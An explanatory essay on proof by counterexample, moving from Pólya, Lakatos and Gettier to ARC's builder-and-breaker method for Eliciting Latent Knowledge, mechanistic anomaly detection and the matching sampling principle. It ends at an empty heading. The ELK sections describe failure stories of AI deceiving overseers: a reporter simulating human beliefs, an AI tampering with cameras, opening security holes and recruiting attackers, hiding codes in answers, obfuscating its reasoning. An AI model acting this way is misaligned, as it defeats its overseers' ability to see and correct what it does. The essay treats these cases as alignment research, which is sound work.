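# Proof by counterexample and the worst-case method in AI alignment research

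## What one counterexample proves, and what it leaves standing

A counterexample is a case that meets a claim's conditions but not its conclusion. The number 9 is a counterexample to "every odd number above 1 is prime" because it is odd and above 1 but equals 3 × 3. Mathematicians use counterexamples to test conjectures, and philosophers use them to test definitions. Since 2021, Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he founded, have also used them to test proposals for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend. ARC counts even a merely plausible story of failure as a counterexample. Most of the ways people read too much into a counterexample, or evade one, already appear in the much older mathematical and philosophical uses.

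A universal claim has the form "every F is G". One F that isn't G makes it false, because "every" allows no exceptions, however rare or strange. Confirming cases don't prove the claim unless they include every F, since any unchecked F might be an exception, and nobody can check them all when there are infinitely many.

Pólya's conjecture shows how long the exception can take to arrive. Count the prime factors of a number with repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd count. Up to 10 the split is five and five. Up to 20 it is twelve odd against eight even. The pattern goes on like this for hundreds of millions of numbers. In 1958 C. B. Haselgrove proved that it had to break somewhere, without producing a number at which it did, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that it first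 breaks at n = 906,150,257, where the even counts go ahead by one. Anyone who had checked the first 900 million cases would have had 900 million confirmations of a false conjecture. (Haselgrove's proof was already a full refutation, by the way. It is enough to know that a counterexample exists.)

### When a single case refutes nothing

A single case can't refute a claim that isn't universal. A heavy smoker who lives to 100 is no counterexample to "smoking usually shortens life". Claims about the safety of AI systems are often claims about rates, and a single case can't refute those either, though the number of cases can be evidence against them. Suppose a manufacturer states that a component fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and a customer sees one failure in 100. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, about one in ten batches of 100 uses will contain a failure, so this one is only weak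 evidence against the claim. Three failures in 100 would be strong evidence, since at that rate three or more would occur by chance only about 1.5 times in 10,000.

A second limit applies even when the claim is universal. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody tests a hypothesis in physics by itself, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951. Deriving a prediction O from a hypothesis H requires further assumptions A₁ to Aₙ about the instruments, the surroundings and so on. The prediction therefore has the form "if H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O". If O turns out false, then H or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

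Astronomers saw both outcomes within a lifetime. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. But the prediction also assumed that astronomers knew of all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law, dropped that assumption and calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a planet closer to the Sun, but no such planet exists. This time the law was wrong, as Einstein showed in 1915 with general relativity.

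### Lakatos and the hollow cube

A theorem seems safer from this trouble, but it too rests on other things: the definitions of its terms and the steps of its proof. Imre Lakatos worked through what follows from that in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue between a teacher and some unusually argumentative pupils, which came out as articles in 1963–64 and as a book in 1976. Their subject is Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

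1. Treat the surface as thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so again the total stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

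Then a pupil brings up a cube with a cubical hollow inside it. Its outer and inner surfaces each have the corners, edges and faces of a cube, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response to a counterexample is to redefine a term to exclude it, for example by saying that the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It keeps the formula true by narrowing the meaning of "polyhedron". Since the same trick works on each new awkward solid, a person who relies on it never has to give up the formula and doesn't learn much. Sometimes the case really is outside what everyone meant by the word. A fair test is whether anyone would have drawn the line there before the case came up.

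Another response is to accept the counterexample and restrict the theorem, but a restriction guessed from a list of known exceptions can exclude too little or too much. "All polyhedra without hollows" still includes a square picture frame, for which the formula fails (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). The theorem is true of "all convex polyhedra", but that restriction excludes an L-shaped block, for which the formula also holds (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

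Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof and find the step that the counterexample breaks. For the hollow cube it is step 1, because removing an outer face leaves the inner surface a closed shell, which can't be stretched flat. The theorem is then restricted to polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This condition admits the L-shaped block, and it excludes the picture frame even if nobody has thought of picture frames yet. But a cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face passes step 1 and still gives 3. It fails at step 2 because the top face is now a ring, and the first line drawn from its inner border to its outer border adds an edge without dividing the face. So the theorem needs a second condition, on the shape of the faces.

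One of the pupils also attacks the proof without disputing the formula. This pupil points out that taking the first triangle from the middle of the flat network removes one face but no edges or corners, which contradicts step 3. The objection is correct, and to repair the step, one has to remove triangles from the border inwards, in an order that never breaks the network apart. But the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls a counterexample to a step local and a counterexample to the conclusion global.

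| Case | V − E + F | Step it breaks | Does the formula fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubical hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Square picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Ordinary cube, middle triangle removed first | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 3 | No |

People who judge arguments often confuse a broken step with a false conclusion. An argument with a broken step doesn't prove its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be broken, and someone still has to find it.

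### A counterexample that needed a proof

Some counterexamples are easy to check once found. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026) reports one from July 2026. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map scales volume near each point, is a non-zero constant. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude Fable 5 found a map from three-dimensional space to itself that meets this condition but has no inverse. Checking the map takes only algebra. It also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because it can be extended to leave the extra coordinates unchanged. It doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

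The invariant subspace problem concerns bounded operators, which are linear maps from a space to itself with a fixed limit on how much they stretch any vector. A subspace is invariant under an operator T if T sends everything in it back into it. In a finite-dimensional complex space, T always has an eigenvector, a vector that it only rescales, and the line through that vector is invariant. The open question was whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace besides the zero vector alone and the whole space. The standard example of such a space is ℓ², the infinite sequences whose squared entries have a finite sum. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, with an operator on ℓ² that has no such subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*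 (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the operator is a limit of simpler ones. Each simpler operator extends a nilpotent operator, one that gives zero when applied enough times, and the nilpotent operators act on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces.

"This operator has no such subspace" is itself a universal claim, about infinitely many subspaces, so nobody could settle it by inspection. The paper assumes that an invariant subspace exists and derives a contradiction. Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. That check doesn't establish that the formal theorem is the one people care about. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate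 checkers and unfolded the formal statement into the definitions of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, to confirm that it concerns closed subspaces of a Hilbert space. Without the word "closed", every operator T would have an invariant subspace, because for any non-zero vector v, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on form one that is too small to be all of ℓ².

The counterexample doesn't affect the earlier positive theorems. Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that compact operators, which behave in some ways like finite-dimensional ones, always have invariant subspaces, and in 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to non-trivial operators that commute with a compact one. Claude's operator isn't in that class. The failed attempts at a full proof fit Lakatos's distinction well. In January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, and withdrew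 it after a gap turned up within days. The gap was a fault in a step, and it didn't settle whether the answer was yes or no. The new operator does settle the question, so the argument for yes in a paper Per Enflo posted in 2023 must contain a mistake, but the operator doesn't show where it is.

The two famous refutations in five months are only two of many recent results, and they don't show that AI systems are mainly good at finding odd cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported at the start of December that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. OpenAI alone released papers on 372 problems in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes most of those results as general proofs and 78 of them, or 21%, as counterexamples.

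### When people dispute the case

Anyone can check that 16 − 24 + 12 is 4, but philosophers often disagree about whether a proposed counterexample really is one. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* describes these conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so the analysis consists of two universal claims, that all knowledge is justified true belief and that all justified true belief is knowledge. As WritePhilosophy's *Counterexamples* points out, a counterexample to either claim is enough to refute the analysis.

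In 1963, Edmund Gettier argued against the second claim, that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, in a paper of about 900 words. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and justified, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge. The example does not refute the other half of the analysis, that knowledge requires justified true belief. It gives no reason to think, for instance, that someone can know something false.

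*Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* sets out the argument in three steps: if the analysis is true, Smith knows; Smith doesn't know; so the analysis is false. The second premise rests on intuition, and Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, questions whether intuition deserves that much trust. Intuitions are often wrong, and Weatherson argues that respecting the faulty ones would mean giving up a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated and idiosyncratic one. The Gettier intuition seems to be of this kind, so perhaps philosophers should have kept the theory and explained why Smith's case misleads people. People also confidently called whales fish, until a better classification showed that they were wrong.

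Weatherson gives a general reason for distrusting the intuition, so his argument is respectable and shouldn't be quickly dismissed as monster-barring. But it depends on what the rival theories look like. Decades of patched definitions of knowledge do look complicated. Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) avoids them by treating knowledge as basic instead of building it out of belief plus other parts. On that view one can accept Gettier's verdict without a messy definition. The verdict isn't very idiosyncratic either. People give the same one about someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock, and in both stories the belief is true by luck. Most epistemologists have stayed with Gettier, and Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, calls the need to accommodate the counterexamples nearly universal in the field.

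Weatherson's caution has more force where the intuition is weaker. In a case Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry looks at a real barn and believes it's a barn, but the district is otherwise full of barn façades. Many philosophers treat this as another counterexample to the traditional analysis, but *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* notes that intuitions divide over whether Henry knows it's a barn. Someone who thinks he does know has no reason to give up the analysis because of this case.

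## How to run a round of builder and breaker

ARC's method tests the universal claim that a proposal works in every plausible situation. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) sets the goal of finding competitive training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, meaning an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. An algorithm is competitive if it needs little more computation than training a comparable model with no alignment measures, so a plausible story in which it needs far more also counts against a proposal. Christiano calls the stories of misalignment "failure stories", and they don't have to be likely.

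Christiano alternates between inventing algorithms and inventing failure stories. This work can be split between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case where it fails. The fullest worked example is Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which ARC published in December 2021.

### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for the owners to operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

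Some actions lead to a video that looks the same as if the diamond were safe, even though it isn't. A thief might leave a fake on the pedestal, or the AI's own actions might make the camera show a false image. But the predictor could only forecast that video by working out the swap or the tampering, so its computation must contain information about what happened. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out. ARC's approach is to add a second output to the model, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions like "Is the diamond in the room?" With an honest reporter, the owners could reject any plan that got a "no", even if they didn't understand how the trick worked.

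### The five steps

Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how the humans reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
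5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This may mean asking for more detail until a contradiction turns up, or showing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new test case (step 2). If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy (step 1). In practice they often go back to step 3 first, so that the builder can improve the desired reporter, perhaps using ideas from the bad one.

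A wrong answer isn't enough for the breaker to win, since a model can be honestly mistaken. The breaker has to show three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what "diamond" and "in the room" mean.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, "the diamond is safe" is clearly wrong. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, it isn't so clear.
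- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign is that it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "knows" or "unambiguous". In a comment under its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, Christiano argues that these terms only have to settle the case at hand, and that they would need to be more precise if every counterexample were borderline. That is a fair defence for the rounds below, in which the diamond is clearly gone, but it would not work for a strategy that survived all the clear cases.

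### Four attempts to get better data

The first strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions. People label only the videos where they are certain what happened, and the builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer these easy questions truthfully will also answer hard ones truthfully.

As a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing how. The humans also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. The predictor's might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the humans' has a single variable for where the diamond is.

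The builder wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which looks up the diamond's position among the predictor's variables and converts it into human terms, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the video to work out what a human would believe after seeing them. If a robber has tampered with the camera flawlessly, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it's safe.

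Training on easy questions can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator. If there are 1,000 questions, all correctly labelled, both reporters score 1,000, and adding more questions doesn't break the tie. Suppose instead that 10 of the 1,000 videos misled the people who labelled them. The human simulator reproduces their 10 mistakes and still scores 1,000. The direct translator gives 10 true answers that are marked wrong and scores 990, so training now favours the human simulator. Random labelling errors don't have this effect, because they lower both scores equally. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they see several promising ways to reduce them and because the tie is a problem even without any.

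Friedl (2026) has since proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. A tie means that the scores don't rule out the human simulator, not that training will produce it. Under the worst-case standard, that possibility is enough for the breaker to win.

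The builder can break the tie by adding training questions that a human watching the video would get wrong. A trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer and scores worse in training.

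So the breaker describes a better simulator, one that does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net. It checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. It only goes wrong on tricks that the predictor also missed, and the direct translator gets those wrong too, so the two score the same again. They differ after training, when the AI tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the improved simulator wouldn't, because nothing in the human's Bayes net represents that fact.

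The same counterexample is worth trying on newer proposals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which adopts the distinction between the two reporters, trains a language model under oversight of varying quality so that in deployment it can answer as if an ideal evaluator were overseeing it. A breaker would ask why the "ideal evaluator" the model learns would be someone who knows everything the model knows, rather than just a very careful human.

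If humans don't know about the transistors, AI assistants could teach them. Researchers have proposed ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check. ARC assumes, for the sake of argument, that these methods work and the assistants are honest. A better-informed operator can then set harder questions and label them correctly.

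This time the breaker wins because the strategy may need too much computation. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, whether or not anyone can understand the result. People and their assistants learn by forming hypotheses, running experiments and following arguments, and there is no reason to expect this to be as efficient. Training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one that only predicts the fold. If bringing humans up to the predictor's level takes much more computation than training the predictor did, the strategy isn't competitive. If the computation is limited to a competitive amount, even the best-informed human lacks some of the predictor's knowledge, and a reporter that simulates this human gets a perfect score in training but can't report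 the knowledge the human lacks. The builder could still win by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can with a similar amount of computation, but Christiano and colleagues didn't see how to show this.

The builder might then propose that humans use gradient descent themselves. In imitative generalisation, a computer searches for the change to the humans' model of the world that most improves their predictions of the videos, and the humans reason with the changed model. The builder hopes the change will add facts about transistors and leave diamonds and robbers as they were. But the best predictive model may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. The humans could then predict the video very well and still be unable to label whether the diamond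 is there.

### Penalising the bad reporter

The builder can also leave the scores tied and add a regulariser, which penalises some feature of the reporter itself. Complexity is an obvious feature to penalise, because the direct translator seems simpler than the human simulator. The translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

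The direct translator may well be shorter when the predictor is small. But its size can grow with the predictor's Bayes net, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the human's. Christiano and colleagues give an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells, while the humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice the space. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, which they argue grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the penalty can favour the simulator.

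The breaker's case against penalizing computation time is weaker, because the direct translator may be able to reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do its own. The breaker must assume that the training questions don't require very hard inference in the human's Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of hard questions would give the direct translator the advantage.

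### Judging a failure story

A breaker who could say anything would win every round. They could always propose a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues avoid counterexamples like this because they expect any realistic regulariser to deal with them. "The AI might turn out to be deceptive" is also unhelpful, because it applies equally to every proposal and gives the builder nothing to fix. A useful failure story includes what the model learned, why that did well in training, and how it later leads to disaster.

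The main test of a story is to add detail and see whether it still makes sense. One story is that an AI trained on human ratings hacks the cameras to make bad outcomes look good. *My research methodology* suggests that the AI might set some configuration files to open a security hole that people can't recognise, then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. These details don't contradict anything known about the world, so the story still makes sense.

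Another of Christiano's stories, about imitative generalisation, failed the test in its first form. In it, an AI models the world atom by atom and predicts its video data by simulating the computer that stores the data. People who adopt this model can predict the video too. Adding a statement about which atoms make up a person or a diamond wouldn't improve their predictions, and it would lower the model's prior probability because the model would assert more. The search for a model therefore leaves the statement out, and people have no way to tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

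The computer running the simulation cannot simulate the whole world in full detail, because it is part of that world. But Christiano found that the failure story did not need such a detailed simulation. The AI has to model some of the world in a rough, high-level way, yet its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien, and the link between its concepts and human ones would still be missing. In Lakatos's terms, the objection was local. A builder who finds a flaw in a failure story should check whether the failure depends on the flawed part.

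Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano can tell when a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. People had worried for years that iterated amplification couldn't handle translation if the humans knew only one of the languages. Shah saw Christiano's later objection as a clearer and more general version of that worry, and asked what had made it decisive. Christiano replied that a failure story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", and doubted there had ever been a time when nobody could tell one about amplification.

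This answer settles who has to argue next, but it doesn't measure plausibility. Two careful people can still disagree about a case, as philosophers do about Henry and the barn, and a low bar will sometimes lead a builder to drop a method that would have worked in practice. Christiano rules out stories that depend on the model being too weak, for instance unable to speak or to grasp roughly what people want. He also rules out stories that contradict a clear assumption about reality that an alignment method might need, in which case the players should state that assumption precisely. So even a disputed story can be useful if the dispute reveals an assumption the builder had been taking for granted.

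A common objection to the ELK rounds is that no real neural network is a pure Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but point out that the test case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so the strategy would have to cope if a predictor did work this way. That is a good reply under the worst-case standard, but it doesn't show that the strategy would fail on real models. For that they rely on a reasonable guess that a messy network probably does something like inference in a Bayes net, among other things, so a solution would have to handle it anyway. Christiano adds in *My research methodology* that he has seen no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. Messiness might still delay failure until models are larger. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the caricature of a method that works up to a billion parameters in a pure Bayes net and up to a trillion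 in a realistic model.

### Choosing which counterexample to raise

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) advises a breaker with several counterexamples to pick the one that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. The point about the resources science requires is a good example. It doesn't depend on how anyone trains the AI assistants, so it applies to both debate and iterated amplification, and ARC could leave their details vague.

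The human simulator applies even more widely. Demski observes that feedback which fits the lesson people mean to teach will also fit a precise model of the feedback process. Any proposal that relies on feedback therefore has to explain why training won't produce such a model. The counterexample can also be adapted to new proposals. Some later proposals tried to expose a human simulator by checking whether it helps with other tasks that involve predicting humans. In response, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a simulator so obfuscated that it doesn't help with those tasks.

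Demski treats the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that works. Plans and objections start out informal, and a breaker who thinks the whole idea is doomed should say why at this stage. If the only objection left is a fiddly technical one, that is good news for the builder, because it suggests the breaker finds the informal plan plausible and now needs the details. Similarly, ARC's breaker first tries to defeat a whole category of strategies, and the builder fills in details only if that proves difficult.

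A feeling that a proposal is broken, however broad, isn't a counterexample. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu, one of the ELK authors, recommends working on the feeling until you can state precisely why the algorithm fails. Xu often spends a day or two on one part of the process but would start to worry after about three, because each part depends on feedback from the others.

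## What to do when every proposal fails

Christiano expects to reach a point where every algorithm considered so far looks doomed in the worst case. He then usually tries to design a new one that handles the difficulty in each known failure story. If he can't think of one, he tests the stories again in more detail.

Studying a story closely can also reveal an assumption about the world that would rule the story out and make alignment possible, and Christiano may then adopt it. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can gain influence by any strategy open to an equally capable misaligned AI. Adopting assumptions becomes monster-barring if the players add a new one for each awkward story. The same test applies here, which is whether anyone would have accepted the assumption before the story came up.

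The last option is to generalise the failures into an argument that the task is impossible. Christiano would also count that as a success, because it would show what any working method has to assume. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, partly because problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science so often end in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one.

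### Working on both sides at once

Researchers in distributed computing, where separate machines cooperate by exchanging messages, have worked like this for decades. Nancy Lynch, who proved many of the field's impossibility results, described the process in 1989. She first tries to show that a solution would also solve some problem already known to be unsolvable. If that doesn't work, she and her colleagues alternate between looking for an algorithm and looking for a proof that none exists, switching whenever they get stuck. Her hunches about whether a problem was solvable had been wrong about half the time, so working on only one side would have been risky. Alternating also helps because the reason one algorithm fails may apply to all of them, and the gap in an impossibility proof may suggest an algorithm.

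A good impossibility result also shows what to change. In the early 1980s Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee agreement among a group of computers if messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash. Michael Ben-Or then dropped the requirement that the algorithm be deterministic, and showed that the computers can reach agreement with probability 1 if they toss coins.

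Lynch says that nobody can fake an impossibility proof, because it makes no sense without an exact statement of the problem. ARC has no exact statement of ELK, since it hasn't formally defined "plausible" or "knows". So a long run of failed proposals is a reason to suspect that ELK is impossible in the worst case, but can't prove that it is. The closest result to a proof so far is Friedl's theorem, which covers only training strategies that depend on an agent's behaviour. Like Ben-Or's coins, the theorem suggests a direction for further work, in this case looking inside the model.

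### The 2022 contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) required a winning strategy to handle every counterexample listed so far, so that a breaker would need to assume something new to defeat it, but didn't require it to solve ELK. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, but nobody won that much.

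The contest is weaker evidence that ELK is hard than 197 independent failures would be. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, and about 90% of them fall into fewer than ten families, each with its own counterexamples.

In one family of proposals, the builder rewards reporters whose answers vary more, or change more when the predictor's internal state changes. This is meant to favor the direct translator, whose answer depends on what really happened, over the human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the video is the same.

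The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a human who saw a certain video would think it 90% likely that the diamond is safe. The reporter uses some digits from the predictor's state like a dice roll, answering "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise. Its answers now vary between situations that look identical, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind got only honourable mentions.

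A natural fix is to reward the reporter for useful answers instead of varied ones. The reporter scores well if a second AI can use its answers to work out the predictor's internal state. Dice rolls may be very hard to use for this, but the reporter can hide a code in its phrasing. That earned another honourable mention, because such codes are nearly always available.

Some builders blocked the code by allowing only a few possible answers and checking the answers for consistency with each other. The breaker then needed a reporter that picks a complete, consistent account of the world to fit the video and hides the code in the choice of account. The breaker has to assume that a reporter can do this efficiently, which isn't obvious. ARC regarded this as a substantial new assumption, so these proposals won prizes even though the breaker had beaten them.

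Another prizewinning family of proposals requires the reporter to be continuous, so the builder penalises reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little. Suppose a robber repeatedly raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, and so on, until the tenth attempt, at about 2 milliseconds, is the first to fit between two frames. Hardly anything in the room differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator answers almost identically. The human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is gone" on the first nine attempts to "the diamond is safe" on the tenth.

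A small change in the predictor's state needn't mean a small change in the world. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the description but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and the human simulator can easily be smoother. Requiring the predictor's state to change smoothly over time doesn't help much, because the world itself isn't always smooth. For example, a slightly harder push can decide whether a ball rolls over a ridge or back down. ARC hadn't found any version of continuity that reliably favours the direct translator.

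### Obfuscation

ARC advises breakers to look for cases where "you get what you train for". If training rewards some measurable sign of honesty, the breaker should look for a dishonest model that produces that sign. Such a model could also use obfuscation to produce signs of honesty that are measured inside the model.

This is how the breaker beat the contestants who tried to expose the human simulator by adapting it to other tasks that involve predicting humans. Any program has more complicated versions that give the same outputs and are much harder to adapt. If the plain simulator is far simpler and faster than the direct translator, training could produce a scrambled version of the simulator that is still simpler and faster than the translator.

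Cryptographers study an extreme form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in a reasonable time which of them a scrambled version came from. Most cryptographers believe this is possible, though milder scrambling is enough to defeat the contest proposals. The difficulty extends beyond human simulators. Any method that looks for bad reasoning in a finished model can fail if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hide that reasoning well enough.

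### Asking why the diamond is on camera

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its approach. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano drops the reporter and asks why the predictor expects the cameras to show a diamond. He starts with cases in which nobody tampered with anything, where the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture also stays the same, but because the robber built the fake to match it. Mechanistic anomaly detection would find the reason in the untampered cases and then check whether it still applies in a new case.

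This approach avoids the human simulator, since nobody trains a model to match human answers about the diamond. It might also catch an AI that behaves well in training only because it expects to benefit later. But it requires a definition of "reason" and a way to find reasons in a large network. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible.

### The matching sampling principle

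By 2025 ARC had settled on the more concrete goal of predicting what a network does on average at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see a catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million runs.

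The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a mechanistic estimate, one worked out from the network's internal computation without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) contrasts this with sampling, using the numbers from Pólya's conjecture. Each number scores +1 if it has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If 1,000 random numbers include 480 even counts and 520 odd ones, sampling gives an estimate of −40/1,000, or −0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that even and odd counts are equally likely and that one number's score is no guide to another's. The unchecked scores should then cancel out, so the estimate is −40/2³⁰, which is almost zero and much closer to the truth.

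The presumption could have been wrong. ARC's claim is that there would then be some structure behind the error, and that a better estimator could use a description of that structure. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this into the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's parameters there is an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the parameters themselves. Given this explanation, the estimator meets three conditions for any tolerance ε:

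1. It takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what one would expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as about 10,000 runs of the network. If the network answers "yes" half the time, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025, which corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point. To keep the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC asks the estimator a random question from a very large set and applies the second condition to the average over questions. The explanation is meant for the estimator, so people don't need to be able to understand it.

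The principle is itself a universal claim about all architectures and all parameters, so one network with no adequate explanation would refute it. Proving that a network has none would be hard, though, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers can use the principle to decide what to work on, but it isn't yet exact enough to meet Lynch's standard.

### Why watch the training

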